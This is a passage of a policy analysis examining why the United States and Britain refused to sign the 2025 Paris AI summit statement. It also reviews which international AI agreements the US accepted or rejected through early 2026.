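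Some people close to Trump did worry about AI. Elon Musk, then running the administration's cost-cutting drive, had warned for years that the technology could threaten humanity, and in 2024 he publicly supported the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. His views may have had little influence, because the same drive soon threatened the institute's parent agency. The national security adviser's role in writing the action plan was probably more important, because it gave an official responsible for threats such as biological weapons a formal say in AI policy, although it did not guarantee that he would use it to support safety testing.

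The evidence that Washington opposed regulation is strong. Trump campaigned against Biden's order, arguing that it hindered innovation, revoked it within hours of taking office, and then told officials to look for anything left over from it that stood in the way. The evidence that he opposed all work on AI danger is much weaker. It consists mostly of omissions, a few cancelled trips and the departure of one director, and he kept an institute and a network that he could have closed in January.

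Later policy partly supports this distinction. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that included some tasks similar to those in the order he had revoked. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order's cybersecurity provisions aim to expand voluntary national security oversight of the most advanced models without requiring licences. But AI had changed a great deal by then, and an administration that accepted voluntary oversight in 2026 might have refused it in 2025.

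For the Seoul commitments, this means shared thresholds with any force had almost no chance of American support by 10 February. Joint testing was still possible, and no published decision ruled out a short statement naming catastrophic risks. But these possibilities only weakly support the cover argument. The government was three weeks old, with no AI plan and no safety institute staff in its delegation, and would have found it easier to decline a new text on AI danger than to work out whether it agreed.

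## Why did the United States refuse to sign in Paris?

The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. The available evidence is the statement, Vance's speech, and press reports that mostly rely on unnamed sources. This evidence points fairly clearly to the statement's language on inclusion, the environment and the United Nations as the reason. It is much less clear whether the Trump administration would have signed a statement about dangerous AI, and one report suggests that it would have objected to that too.

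### What the signatories agreed to

The statement, published by the Élysée, covers only civil uses of AI. The signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and coordinated international governance. They promised hardly any action apart from the public-interest platform and the observatories, and nothing in the text would have bound an American company.

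Much of the statement concerns other international bodies. The signatories acknowledged work by UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and the G20. They presented their actions as a way to speed up progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, and called for a "global reflection" on AI governance that would include safety, humanitarian law, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

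The word "inclusive" appears five times in the statement, counting the title, and mostly refers to who takes part in discussions about AI and who gets to use the technology. "Diversity" appears twice, once about the "AI ecosystem" and once about languages. A French diplomat could reasonably have considered these words ordinary UN vocabulary. But Trump had attacked diversity programmes on his first day in office, and few American officials would have wanted to explain to the White House that the statement used the word in a different sense.

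The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement. The signatories promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning roughly the spread of false or manipulated information. They do not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control or risk thresholds. They praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety, but they only "note" the voluntary commitments made there, a verb diplomats use to acknowledge something without endorsing it.

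So the signatories singled out a danger on which the new US administration was especially hostile to government action. In his speech, Vance complained about European rules against "so-called misinformation", which he treated as censorship. The Paris statement kept almost nothing from the Bletchley Declaration for any American officials who still believed in it, and it promised something that officials who agreed with Vance opposed.

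France had settled this wording early. The news site Transformer's *Leaked* includes a draft dated 30 January, ten days after Trump's inauguration. The body of the signed statement matches that draft, apart from the number of countries attending. One sentence differs in the Council of the EU's copy of 7 February, but the signed statement went back to the January wording. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all the national delegations that voted had endorsed the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

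According to a Worldcrunch analysis of the refusal, diplomats usually negotiate such a text for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages in brackets for the leaders. The January draft has no brackets. If American negotiators asked for changes later, they got none in the body of the text. One late change moved the text further from the American position by adding a footnote that ties its call for dialogue to the World Summit on the Information Society, another UN process.

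The week before the summit, Transformer reported that the focus on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability made an American signature doubtful. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British AI safety institute, told the site that signing something like the draft would not be in the new administration's interests. His own complaint was that the draft consisted of platitudes and had nothing concrete about technical research or government testing.

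### Vance's speech

Vance opened his speech on 11 February by saying "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and was pleased to find a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conversations in Paris (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025).

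He then said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and that the United States would be the partner of choice for countries and businesses that wanted to use it. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that his government would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool of authoritarian censorship. Finally, he said that AI would create jobs and would "never replace human beings".

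He mainly criticised the European Union, naming two of its laws: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data. Neither is primarily a law about AI. He said that smaller firms faced endless compliance costs under the GDPR, and that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also criticised friendly countries for driving reliable power off their grids when the AI industry badly needed it.

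These complaints do not explain the refusal well, because the signatories proposed none of the regulation Vance attacked. They even agreed with him on some points. They wanted innovation to thrive, favoured open models and opposed market concentration, while Vance wanted a "level playing field" for small developers and warned against domination by "massive players". If the United States had cared only about the burden on its companies, it could have signed the statement and Vance could have given the same speech.

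Vance's second target was China, which he did not name. In Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities, and he promised to block such efforts. DW reported this as a veiled warning about China, which signed the statement the same day. According to *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in The Times of London, Vance had also walked out of Macron's gala dinner in protest at comments by China. None of the published accounts of American objections cites reluctance to sign alongside China as a reason, and the two countries had both signed at Bletchley.

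Vance was dismissive of the dangers of AI itself. The American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who was appalled by the speech, quoted its main passages in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", Vance said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Mowshowitz called this false, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all fought the relevant rules. Vance also warned that holding back on things that "could be conceived as dangerous, like AI" would put the whole American project at stake.

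Vance did not discuss biological weapons or loss of control, so he neither accepted nor rejected what ministers had agreed in Seoul about those dangers. He did take seriously the threat of a hostile government with stolen American technology. A host who wanted an American signature could have started from that security problem. But Vance's answer to it was to protect American AI from theft, and he showed no interest in testing models with other countries.

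He was friendlier to cooperation than his reputation from that day suggests. He said that being the leader did not mean the United States wanted "to go it alone", and he asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. He thereby accepted, at least formally, that such regimes should exist. But this matters little, because by partnership he seems to have mostly meant other countries buying American products.

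We can only infer how far Vance's speech explains the refusal. One scholar quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* looked for the American reasons in the speech and saw its central idea as a move away from a preoccupation with safety. This is a fair summary of the speech but a strange reason to reject the Paris statement, since France had already made the same move. The speech also had purposes beyond AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), Vance was using the summit and that week's security conference in Munich to project Trump's "forceful new style of diplomacy".

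Vance's speech represented more than his own views. Mowshowitz noted that David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, called it "brilliant", and that Sriram Krishnan, the adviser who travelled with Vance, also endorsed it.

### The objections that journalists and analysts reported

The Times report on the refusal gives the most specific account of the negotiations. According to the report, the administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove that kind of language. The report also lists the phrase about "taking into account international frameworks" among the passages at issue. It does not identify its sources for this.

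CSIS gave a similar list of objections, writing that the United States "reportedly chafed" at an excessive focus on multilateralism (working through bodies made up of many states) and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. The complaint about multilateralism goes back to the Financial Times, which cited an official from a country that signed. That official may well have known what the Americans said in the negotiations, but was on the other side, and a disappointed European diplomat would be inclined to say that Washington dislikes multilateralism anyway.

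A third account, from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes on AI governance, matters most to the dispute over the summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he recalled a first-day report in The Times that the United States had "stipulated" that the statement must not refer to existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations.

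| Reported American objection | Who reported it | Basis | In the signed statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inclusive and sustainable" language | The Times | No source given | Yes, in the title and the body |
| Too much multilateralism | CSIS | Anonymous official of a signatory state, at second hand | Yes, throughout |
| Diversity | CSIS | Second hand | Yes, but about languages and the AI ecosystem |
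| The environment | CSIS, RUSI | Second hand | Yes |
| Any mention of the UN | RUSI | Second hand, from The Times | Yes |
| Any mention of existential risk | RUSI | Second hand, from The Times | No |
| A preoccupation with safety | University of Oxford | Inference from Vance's speech | No |

None of these objections is official, but the ones about social and multilateral language are quite credible. Several outlets reported them, the words they concern are in the text, and they match both what outsiders had predicted and what Trump was doing at home and in the UN system that month. The accounts may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had come from a different negotiator.

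There is less evidence for the claim about existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeated a newspaper report and did not say he knew of the demand himself. Mowshowitz also wrote that the American delegation had demanded the removal of the passages on risk, but he quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh's reaction in support, so his post may not be independent confirmation.

The drafts also make it unlikely that France left out existential risk to please Washington. The 30 January draft already omitted the subject but included the environment and the United Nations, which both stayed in until the end. If France had been giving in to the three American conditions, it is unlikely to have met one and ignored the other two. French officials had their own reasons for leaving out catastrophic risk, and had acted on them for months. If the Americans did demand its exclusion, the draft probably already omitted it.

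But the demand would still matter for the counterfactual, because it would show how the administration intended to treat a text that did mention existential risk. It would be the only direct evidence that the administration had a view on mentioning existential risk in February 2025, rather than just a general dislike of regulation.

### Why Britain refused

Unlike the American government, the British government explained why it refused to sign. On the day of the refusal, the prime minister's spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but had complaints about global governance and national security. Ministers repeated these complaints for months, including Lord Vallance in an answer to the House of Lords that February and Twycross (2025) in a letter to another peer in July.

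Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, gave Britain's fullest official explanation on 7 March. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security, but had not reached agreement on every part. So Britain, a US ally that had hosted the first summit, asked France for more on security and did not get enough. The British government has not published its proposed wording, and "security" could mean anything from a sentence on cyber attacks to the thresholds from Seoul.

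Many people thought Britain was simply following the United States, but a Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The Oxford commentary attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington and partly to an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. heise online's *AI summit in Paris* cited reports that London saw little sense in a declaration without the leading AI nation. Writing for the regulatory news service MLex, Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) mentioned similar speculation, although Clark told journalists that there were areas of the text "that we didn't quite agree with".

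The two explanations are compatible, since Britain could have found the text weak on security but been willing to sign it until the Americans dropped out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, gave the sceptics some support when he said in the Times report that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. But a complaint about an omission is hard to tie to any particular passage, and it is convenient for a government that wants to avoid offending either side.

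Britain also seems not to have shared the American objections. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it cannot have objected to the word "sustainable". The day before the refusal, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to appease Washington and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies.

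### What the reasons imply for a different text

Meeting the British and American objections would have required different changes to France's text. Adding a paragraph on national security might have satisfied Britain, if its stated reasons were its real ones. It would not have addressed the American objections, because the references to inclusion, the environment and the United Nations would have remained.

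The other way was to replace the statement with a short text about security alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for something like this for the next summit in his RUSI commentary. He wrote that rules aimed only at the most advanced models threaten Vance's programme less than broad regulation across society does, so American support "should be more easily achieved with a narrower focus". He thought it would be a mistake to keep mixing extreme risks with diversity and other social questions in one document.

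His argument is reasonable but seems to conflict with the report he relayed in the same commentary. If the Americans had ruled out any mention of existential risk, they would have rejected a text about the survival of humanity even faster than the one France wrote. The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish the phrase "existential risk" from the dangers it describes. An administration might refuse to talk about existential risk, which it associated with its political opponents and with calls for regulation, and still agree that nobody should help terrorists make a biological weapon. A text confined to weapons, cyber attacks and the theft of models could have avoided every objection in the press reports.

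A safety-focused summit might have drawn American objections that never came up in Paris because France gave the Americans no reason to make them. The United States might well have objected to shared thresholds, for example, since Vance said that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations.

The most pessimistic reading is that the administration would have refused any joint text that month. This reading has some support, because the United States refused the Paris statement even though it was not legally binding and required almost nothing of the country. But the refusal is also consistent with an objection to particular words, since the text contained little else to object to. Vance's remarks about partnership count slightly against the pessimistic reading, and the American signature in New Delhi a year later shows that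 refusing all joint texts was not a lasting policy.

The reported objections therefore support the cover argument on one point, because France had filled its text with language this administration was almost certain to reject. The prior-policy argument depends on the report about existential risk being true, or on other evidence that the White House would have refused to sign a plain statement about weapons. Vance's contempt for "hand-wringing" makes that refusal plausible, but he was speaking at a summit where nobody had asked him to sign such a statement.

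## Did the French agenda make it easier for the United States to leave?

France's agenda probably made it a little easier for the United States to refuse to sign, mainly because the people who would have defended a safety-focused declaration had no reason to defend this one. There is no good evidence that this changed what the Trump administration did. Most critics after the summit complained only that it had failed, which doesn't support the argument that its agenda gave the United States political cover to refuse.

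### Who makes the argument

Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the International AI Safety Report, wrote that world leaders needed to take AI's risks much more seriously and that the summit "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on the risks of AI, the economic transition, and keeping democracies in the lead, a goal Vance would have agreed with.

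Others were harsher. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. MacCarthy (2025) quotes him and disagrees in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, asked people to imagine a climate summit that was renamed an energy summit, raised millions for fossil fuels and never mentioned climate change.

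These remarks are about what the summit ignored, but they don't explain why the United States refused to sign. They could all be true even if Washington would have refused any text.

Two critics went further and blamed the summit for the American and British refusals to sign. Wildeford wrote that France's "ill-advised statement fractured the international community", and he presented the refusals as the result. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, went on BBC World to discuss how a "missed opportunity" had resulted in the refusals, according to the institute's newsletter, *Meet PERCEY*. The cover argument makes the larger claim that France's choice helped the United States leave cooperation on AI risk altogether. That claim is hard to find in print from February 2025. It is best understood as a reconstruction that combines Wildeford's point about the signatures with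 the other critics' regret about what happened to Bletchley.

Several critics put much of the blame on Washington. Mowshowitz wrote that "we shouldn't entirely blame the French", because he believed the American delegation had demanded the removal of the passages on risk. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, wrote of the summit's "real failures" but thought that international agreement on AI was cracking under "Trumpian politics". Ó hÉigeartaigh came closer to the prior-policy argument in his RUSI commentary. He described Paris as partly an adaptation to "post-election political realities", and admitted that he and many others had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

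The cover argument still deserves a test, because France's agenda could have helped the United States leave in at least four ways.

### No safety text to reject

The best-supported American objections to the Paris statement were to its language on inclusion, the environment and the United Nations, and none of the accounts of the summit mentions an American official renouncing the Bletchley Declaration. The Trump administration refused to sign without attacking the Bletchley and Seoul texts, as an administration that wanted to avoid an open break with them would have done.

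The draft also gave observers an explanation for a US refusal before it happened, and that explanation didn't involve catastrophic risk. Transformer had pointed to the words "diversity" and "inclusivity" the week before. On the opening day, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) cited sources who thought the United States was unlikely to sign.

The administration would have behaved the same way if it had never thought about the earlier summits. If the White House had worried about seeming to abandon Bletchley, Vance could easily have added a sentence promising to keep working with allies on, say, biological weapons, but he didn't. It also isn't obvious that an open break would have hurt Trump at home. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden, and Trump had campaigned on cancelling Biden's AI policy.

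The Americans reportedly ruled out any mention of existential risk. Torchio treats this as established, although the public evidence is thin. If it is true, Washington wanted the safety text left out, and France wasn't simply handing it an excuse. The demand would also be some evidence that the Americans preferred not to argue against such language in public. A government that doesn't care how a refusal looks has little need to get words removed from a draft in private, since it can just decline to sign. However, delegations also ask for deletions as a matter of routine.

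A safety-focused declaration might also have been easy for the United States to reject. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for progressive social policies. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship around race and gender. Kraus infers that the administration may be suspicious of any international discussion of AI risk, even when only small parts of it touch on such subjects. If he is right, a declaration with "safety" in its title would have given the White House an excuse to reject it, even if the text addressed risks such as pathogens.

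### A host who had already changed the subject

The summit's hosts had been avoiding AI safety for a day when Vance announced that he had not come to talk about it. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Campos and Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told them that "the biggest risk could be missing out". OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders, in private meetings, were more interested in getting large data centres built than in discussing safety. Macron had advertised French nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", adapted from Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

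Vance's contempt for safety seems to have met little argument, as one would expect in these conditions. Axios found that neither his speech nor the two refusals dampened enthusiasm much. According to CSIS, Ursula von der Leyen spoke straight after him and was also optimistic, saying that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". Most of the people who would have objected were at other events. CSIS wrote that everyone except industry and investors seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some of the roughly 100 side events dealt with loss of control, and outside organisations had hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

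The dissent inside the Grand Palais concerned the subjects France had chosen. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years. The scholar Kate Crawford saw a rupture between people who wanted expansion without guard rails and a "public interest camp" that cared about labour, sustainability and oversight. This modestly supports the cover argument, since another agenda would have changed what people argued about. At a summit about safety, Bengio could have presented his findings to the leaders, and Vance might have had to speak after him.

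That would have been more awkward for Vance, but he showed no sign of minding. He spent much of his speech attacking European laws in front of the people responsible for them, and left before von der Leyen could answer. The Europeans did disagree with him about those laws, at least in part, and it did not make him more careful.

On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, Axios's sources already expected the United States to refuse to sign, so the reception of his speech can hardly have influenced that decision. It may have influenced the aftermath, because nobody seems to have asked the Americans in public what would happen to the work on thresholds. They therefore never had to give an answer that journalists or allies could hold them to.

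### A text that safety advocates did not want signed

The best evidence that the French agenda made it easier for the United States to leave is that some people worried about AI risk opposed signing the declaration. Before the summit closed, the Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign because it considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the United States declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Daniel Eth, another commentator worried about catastrophic risk, argued that the United States should refuse to sign a text that didn't address weapons and loss of control. Afterwards he wrote that he was "proud of the US & UK for not signing on".

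Wildeford was also glad that the Americans had refused to sign, and he listed seven points on which he thought Vance was right, including that the United States should not "go it alone" on AI. Even Mowshowitz agreed that refusing was right.

The US administration, which had just cancelled its predecessor's AI order, refused to sign an international statement on AI, and several of the people most worried about AI approved of the refusal. They would almost certainly have condemned the administration for refusing a text with thresholds for biological weapons, because they had criticized the French text for lacking such measures.

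Their approval had limits. Mowshowitz thought the Americans had refused for the wrong reasons. Connor Axiotes, whom he quotes, was unsure how happy to be, since neither government seemed to have taken a stand for safety. Campos and Touzet wrote that one could read the British refusal as a "willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy", but they did not say the same of the American refusal. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter called the refusals "another miss" for meaningful cooperation. This is in tension with the institute's earlier call not to sign, although one can oppose signing a text and still regret that governments could not agree on a better one.

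People with other priorities did criticise the refusals. Computer Weekly reported strong criticism from "a range of voices". Three Oxford academics, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, wrote in their commentary *The Paris AI Summit* that the leading democracies had failed in their responsibility to find a cooperative approach. Some of the criticism was aimed only at Britain. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, for example, issued a press release on the day titled *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). Britain had hosted the first summit and had a reputation in the field to protect, so the approval of safety advocates probably mattered more to the British government than to the American one.

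Safety advocates' approval probably did not matter much in Washington, and no American official seems to have cited it. Many of them were angry about Vance's speech. Mowshowitz wrote that the administration meant to hasten "our collective annihilation", while Trump's AI advisers praised the speech. This is only a rough test, but if the administration could ignore such criticism, more of it over an unsigned declaration would have made little difference.

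### Allies who moved in the same direction

Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a new agreement with Anthropic. It said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which Kraus describes as a retreat from its 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

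Britain, which started the summits, dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name within days of refusing to sign in Paris. This helped anyone who wanted to say that the world had moved on from AI safety. But Britain kept working on most of the risks ministers had discussed in Seoul, including weapons and cyber risks, and set aside the ones American conservatives disliked most. MacCarthy argued that the new name matched what the institute had already been doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was still saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The renaming therefore gave the Americans less political cover than the headlines suggested, though it did show them how a government could keep testing AI without calling the work "safety".

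Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) noted that Europe also appeared to be having second thoughts about its strict rules. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. American companies had criticised the proposal.

These changes fit the cover argument only if France's agenda helped to cause them, or if they made the American exit easier. The British renaming came after the refusal, so it cannot have made the refusal easier. In two accounts, the allies were following Washington. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the European shift to a "Trump factor", in which the United States used tariff threats and its absence from joint efforts to push the EU towards the American model. Kraus, writing six months later, also named the Trump administration's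 influence as the chief cause of the wider retreat, and suggested that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump would hesitate to push AI policies he disliked.

Kraus thinks Trump is only part of the explanation. France was questioning the liability directive well before the American election, and it began campaigning to loosen the AI Act only 18 months after proposing that the law cover general-purpose models. He attributes that reversal to the release of ChatGPT and the rise of Mistral in between. France therefore shifted early, but this doesn't show that Britain or the Commission shifted because of the summit.

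The way France ran the event does seem partly responsible for some European officials losing interest in the summits. They told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more of them, because this one had produced so few tangible results, and would rather work through the United Nations and other existing bodies. If its allies no longer valued the series, an American government that had walked out would have had little reason to come back. The series did continue, however, and India held the next summit a year later.

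### Why not sign and bury the subject?

Some commentators thought France was right to push extreme risks aside, and a few of them thought the United States should have signed for that reason. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, made the case most directly. He considered fears of human extinction "far-fetched" and believed that politicians had adopted the loosely defined phrase "AI safety" partly to placate people who held those fears. By signing, he wrote, the United States and Britain "could have cemented the marginalization of speculative AI risks". He called their refusal a missed opportunity, a phrase Amodei had also used, but for nearly the opposite complaint.

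Tasioulas and colleagues also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, though they cared more about democratic cooperation, and they regretted that the two governments had not signed. A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, an initiative that promotes online trade in developing countries, called the summit a success that had brought "much-needed clarity" to the debate.

MacCarthy's argument counts against the view that the United States refused to sign mainly because it was hostile to talk of catastrophe. If that had been the main motive, the French text would have been close to ideal, since it left out extinction, loss of control and thresholds, and an American signature would have helped to make the omission permanent. In this respect, France's agenda gave the United States a reason to stay, on terms that should have suited Vance. The administration still refused, presumably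 because it disliked the rest of the text more than it valued the omission.

But MacCarthy's own position is hard to square with the text he wanted signed. He doesn't take extinction scenarios seriously, but he listed disinformation, cyber attacks and help for non-experts who want chemical or biological weapons as real risks that developers have to manage in the model itself. He also praised the British and American institutes for jointly testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in late 2024. Ministers in Seoul had addressed weapons and control risks together, and France dropped both. Signing in Paris would therefore have endorsed the neglect of both, including the weapons risks that MacCarthy takes seriously.

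### A government that did not need an excuse

The main reply to the cover argument is that cover only helps a government that fears the consequences of leaving, and Trump's first-day exits from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement suggest that he did not. *Weekly Roundup (February 12, 2025)* (2025), a research blog post, concluded the day after the summit that, whatever the faults of the text, the United States did not seem to want to be part of anything multilateral. Kraus adds a later example in which there was no text to object to. That summer the administration withdrew most of its officials from the Aspen Security Forum, an American conference, and accused it of promoting "the evil of globalism".

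This reply is convincing about Trump and Vance. It weakens all four versions of the cover argument, which assume that the administration would have minded an open break, a hostile audience, angry safety advocates or isolation from its allies. In February 2025 the administration was accepting similar consequences on much larger issues, such as trade.

This argument is less convincing for the rest of the government. Officials who wanted to continue joint testing still worked at the Commerce Department's institute, and Mowshowitz was "highly confident" that some people in the administration did not share Vance's view of the risks. Such people can cite an international commitment when arguing with their superiors, even if the president would not be embarrassed to break it. A text on biological weapons, open for signature in Paris, would have forced somebody in the White House to ask the national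 security staff for their opinion. The French text gave the White House no reason to ask, and it contained little that an official would have thought worth defending.

Britain's refusal to sign may also have given the United States political cover. If the text had dealt with national security and Britain had signed it, the United States might have been the only major AI power to refuse. Instead, headlines paired the two countries, which made the American decision look less isolated and let commentators treat it as a judgement on a poor document. Being the only one to refuse a security text would have been harder to explain to allies. But the administration was prepared to threaten those same allies with tariffs, so it would probably have found an explanation or not tried to give one.

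## Which international AI agreements did the United States accept or refuse after Paris?

Between March 2025 and August 2026 the United States refused most of the international AI texts put to it, but it signed the New Delhi Declaration and kept its testing institute in the network of such institutes. The Trump administration usually opposed giving the United Nations a leading role. It is much harder to tell how the administration viewed plain statements about catastrophic risk, because the record contains no clear case of one.

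| Forum | Date | Subject | Force | Role of international bodies | US decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute network | June 2025 onwards | Methods for testing advanced models | Voluntary | None, national agencies run it | Stayed in | To strengthen the science of evaluation |
| G7 summit, Kananaskis | June 2025 | Adoption of AI, energy | Voluntary | None above the seven governments | Accepted | Joint text only |
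| UN General Assembly | August 2025 | Creating a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance | Non-binding | UN runs both | Let it pass without a vote | None reported |
| UN General Assembly | December 2025 | Three resolutions on AI and weapons | Non-binding | UN hosts further talks | Voted against all three | On military AI: UN control would violate sovereignty |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Evidence on the risks of advanced AI | No duties | UN, EU and OECD nominated advisers | Declined to back it | None given |
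| Military AI summit, A Coruña | February 2026 | Principles for AI in warfare | Voluntary | None, Spain hosted | Did not endorse | None reported |
| UN General Assembly | February 2026 | Appointing the scientific panel | Advisory panel | UN runs it | Voted against | UN overreach |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Access, adoption, skills, security | Voluntary | None | Signed | None for the signature |

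### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026. By the Saturday after it, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the closing text, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States endorsed the text, as did its rivals China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

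Signing the New Delhi declaration committed the United States to very little. The full text, published in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. The signatories mostly "take note of" initiatives: a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions, and some guidance on retraining workers. They did not promise to fund or join any of them.

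The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of the earlier summits. The signatories noted that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, but did not say what those aspects were. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration, and the signatories did not mention the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which even the Paris statement had praised. The United States therefore signed a weaker text on catastrophic risk than the one it had refused a year earlier.

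The two texts otherwise cover many of the same subjects. Both endorse wider access to AI, help for workers and less wasteful use of energy. But the Indian hosts avoided nearly all the vocabulary that had reportedly offended American officials in Paris. They replaced "sustainable" with "energy efficient" and "inclusive" with "democratizing AI resources". They also left out the United Nations, gender and diversity, and added a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty". Because the subjects were so similar, the administration's signature in New Delhi is decent evidence that it had objected more to the Paris statement's wording and UN references than to its subjects.

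American negotiators may have asked for the voluntary and industry-led wording, but there is no proof of this. The wording was already in the revised draft of 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), and the final version differs only in small language corrections. The draft does not identify who asked for the earlier revisions. India may also have chosen mild wording to collect as many signatures as possible.

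The comparison with Paris is also weak because the New Delhi summit took place a year later. By then the administration had published its AI plan, with international partnerships as one of three pillars, and it had announcements to make at the summit. A similar text might have failed in Paris because the administration had not yet decided what it wanted from such meetings.

### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

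Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had used the Paris summit to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He said the administration had stated its position many times: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" in international forums, citing the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

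Kratsios was about as dismissive of safety as Vance had been. He said a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also spoke of "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", which supports Kraus's suspicion, described earlier, that American conservatives associate talk of AI risk with progressive social policy. He did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. At home, he accepted that some rules were needed, including rules to protect children and prevent censorship, because he thought people would not adopt a technology they did not trust.

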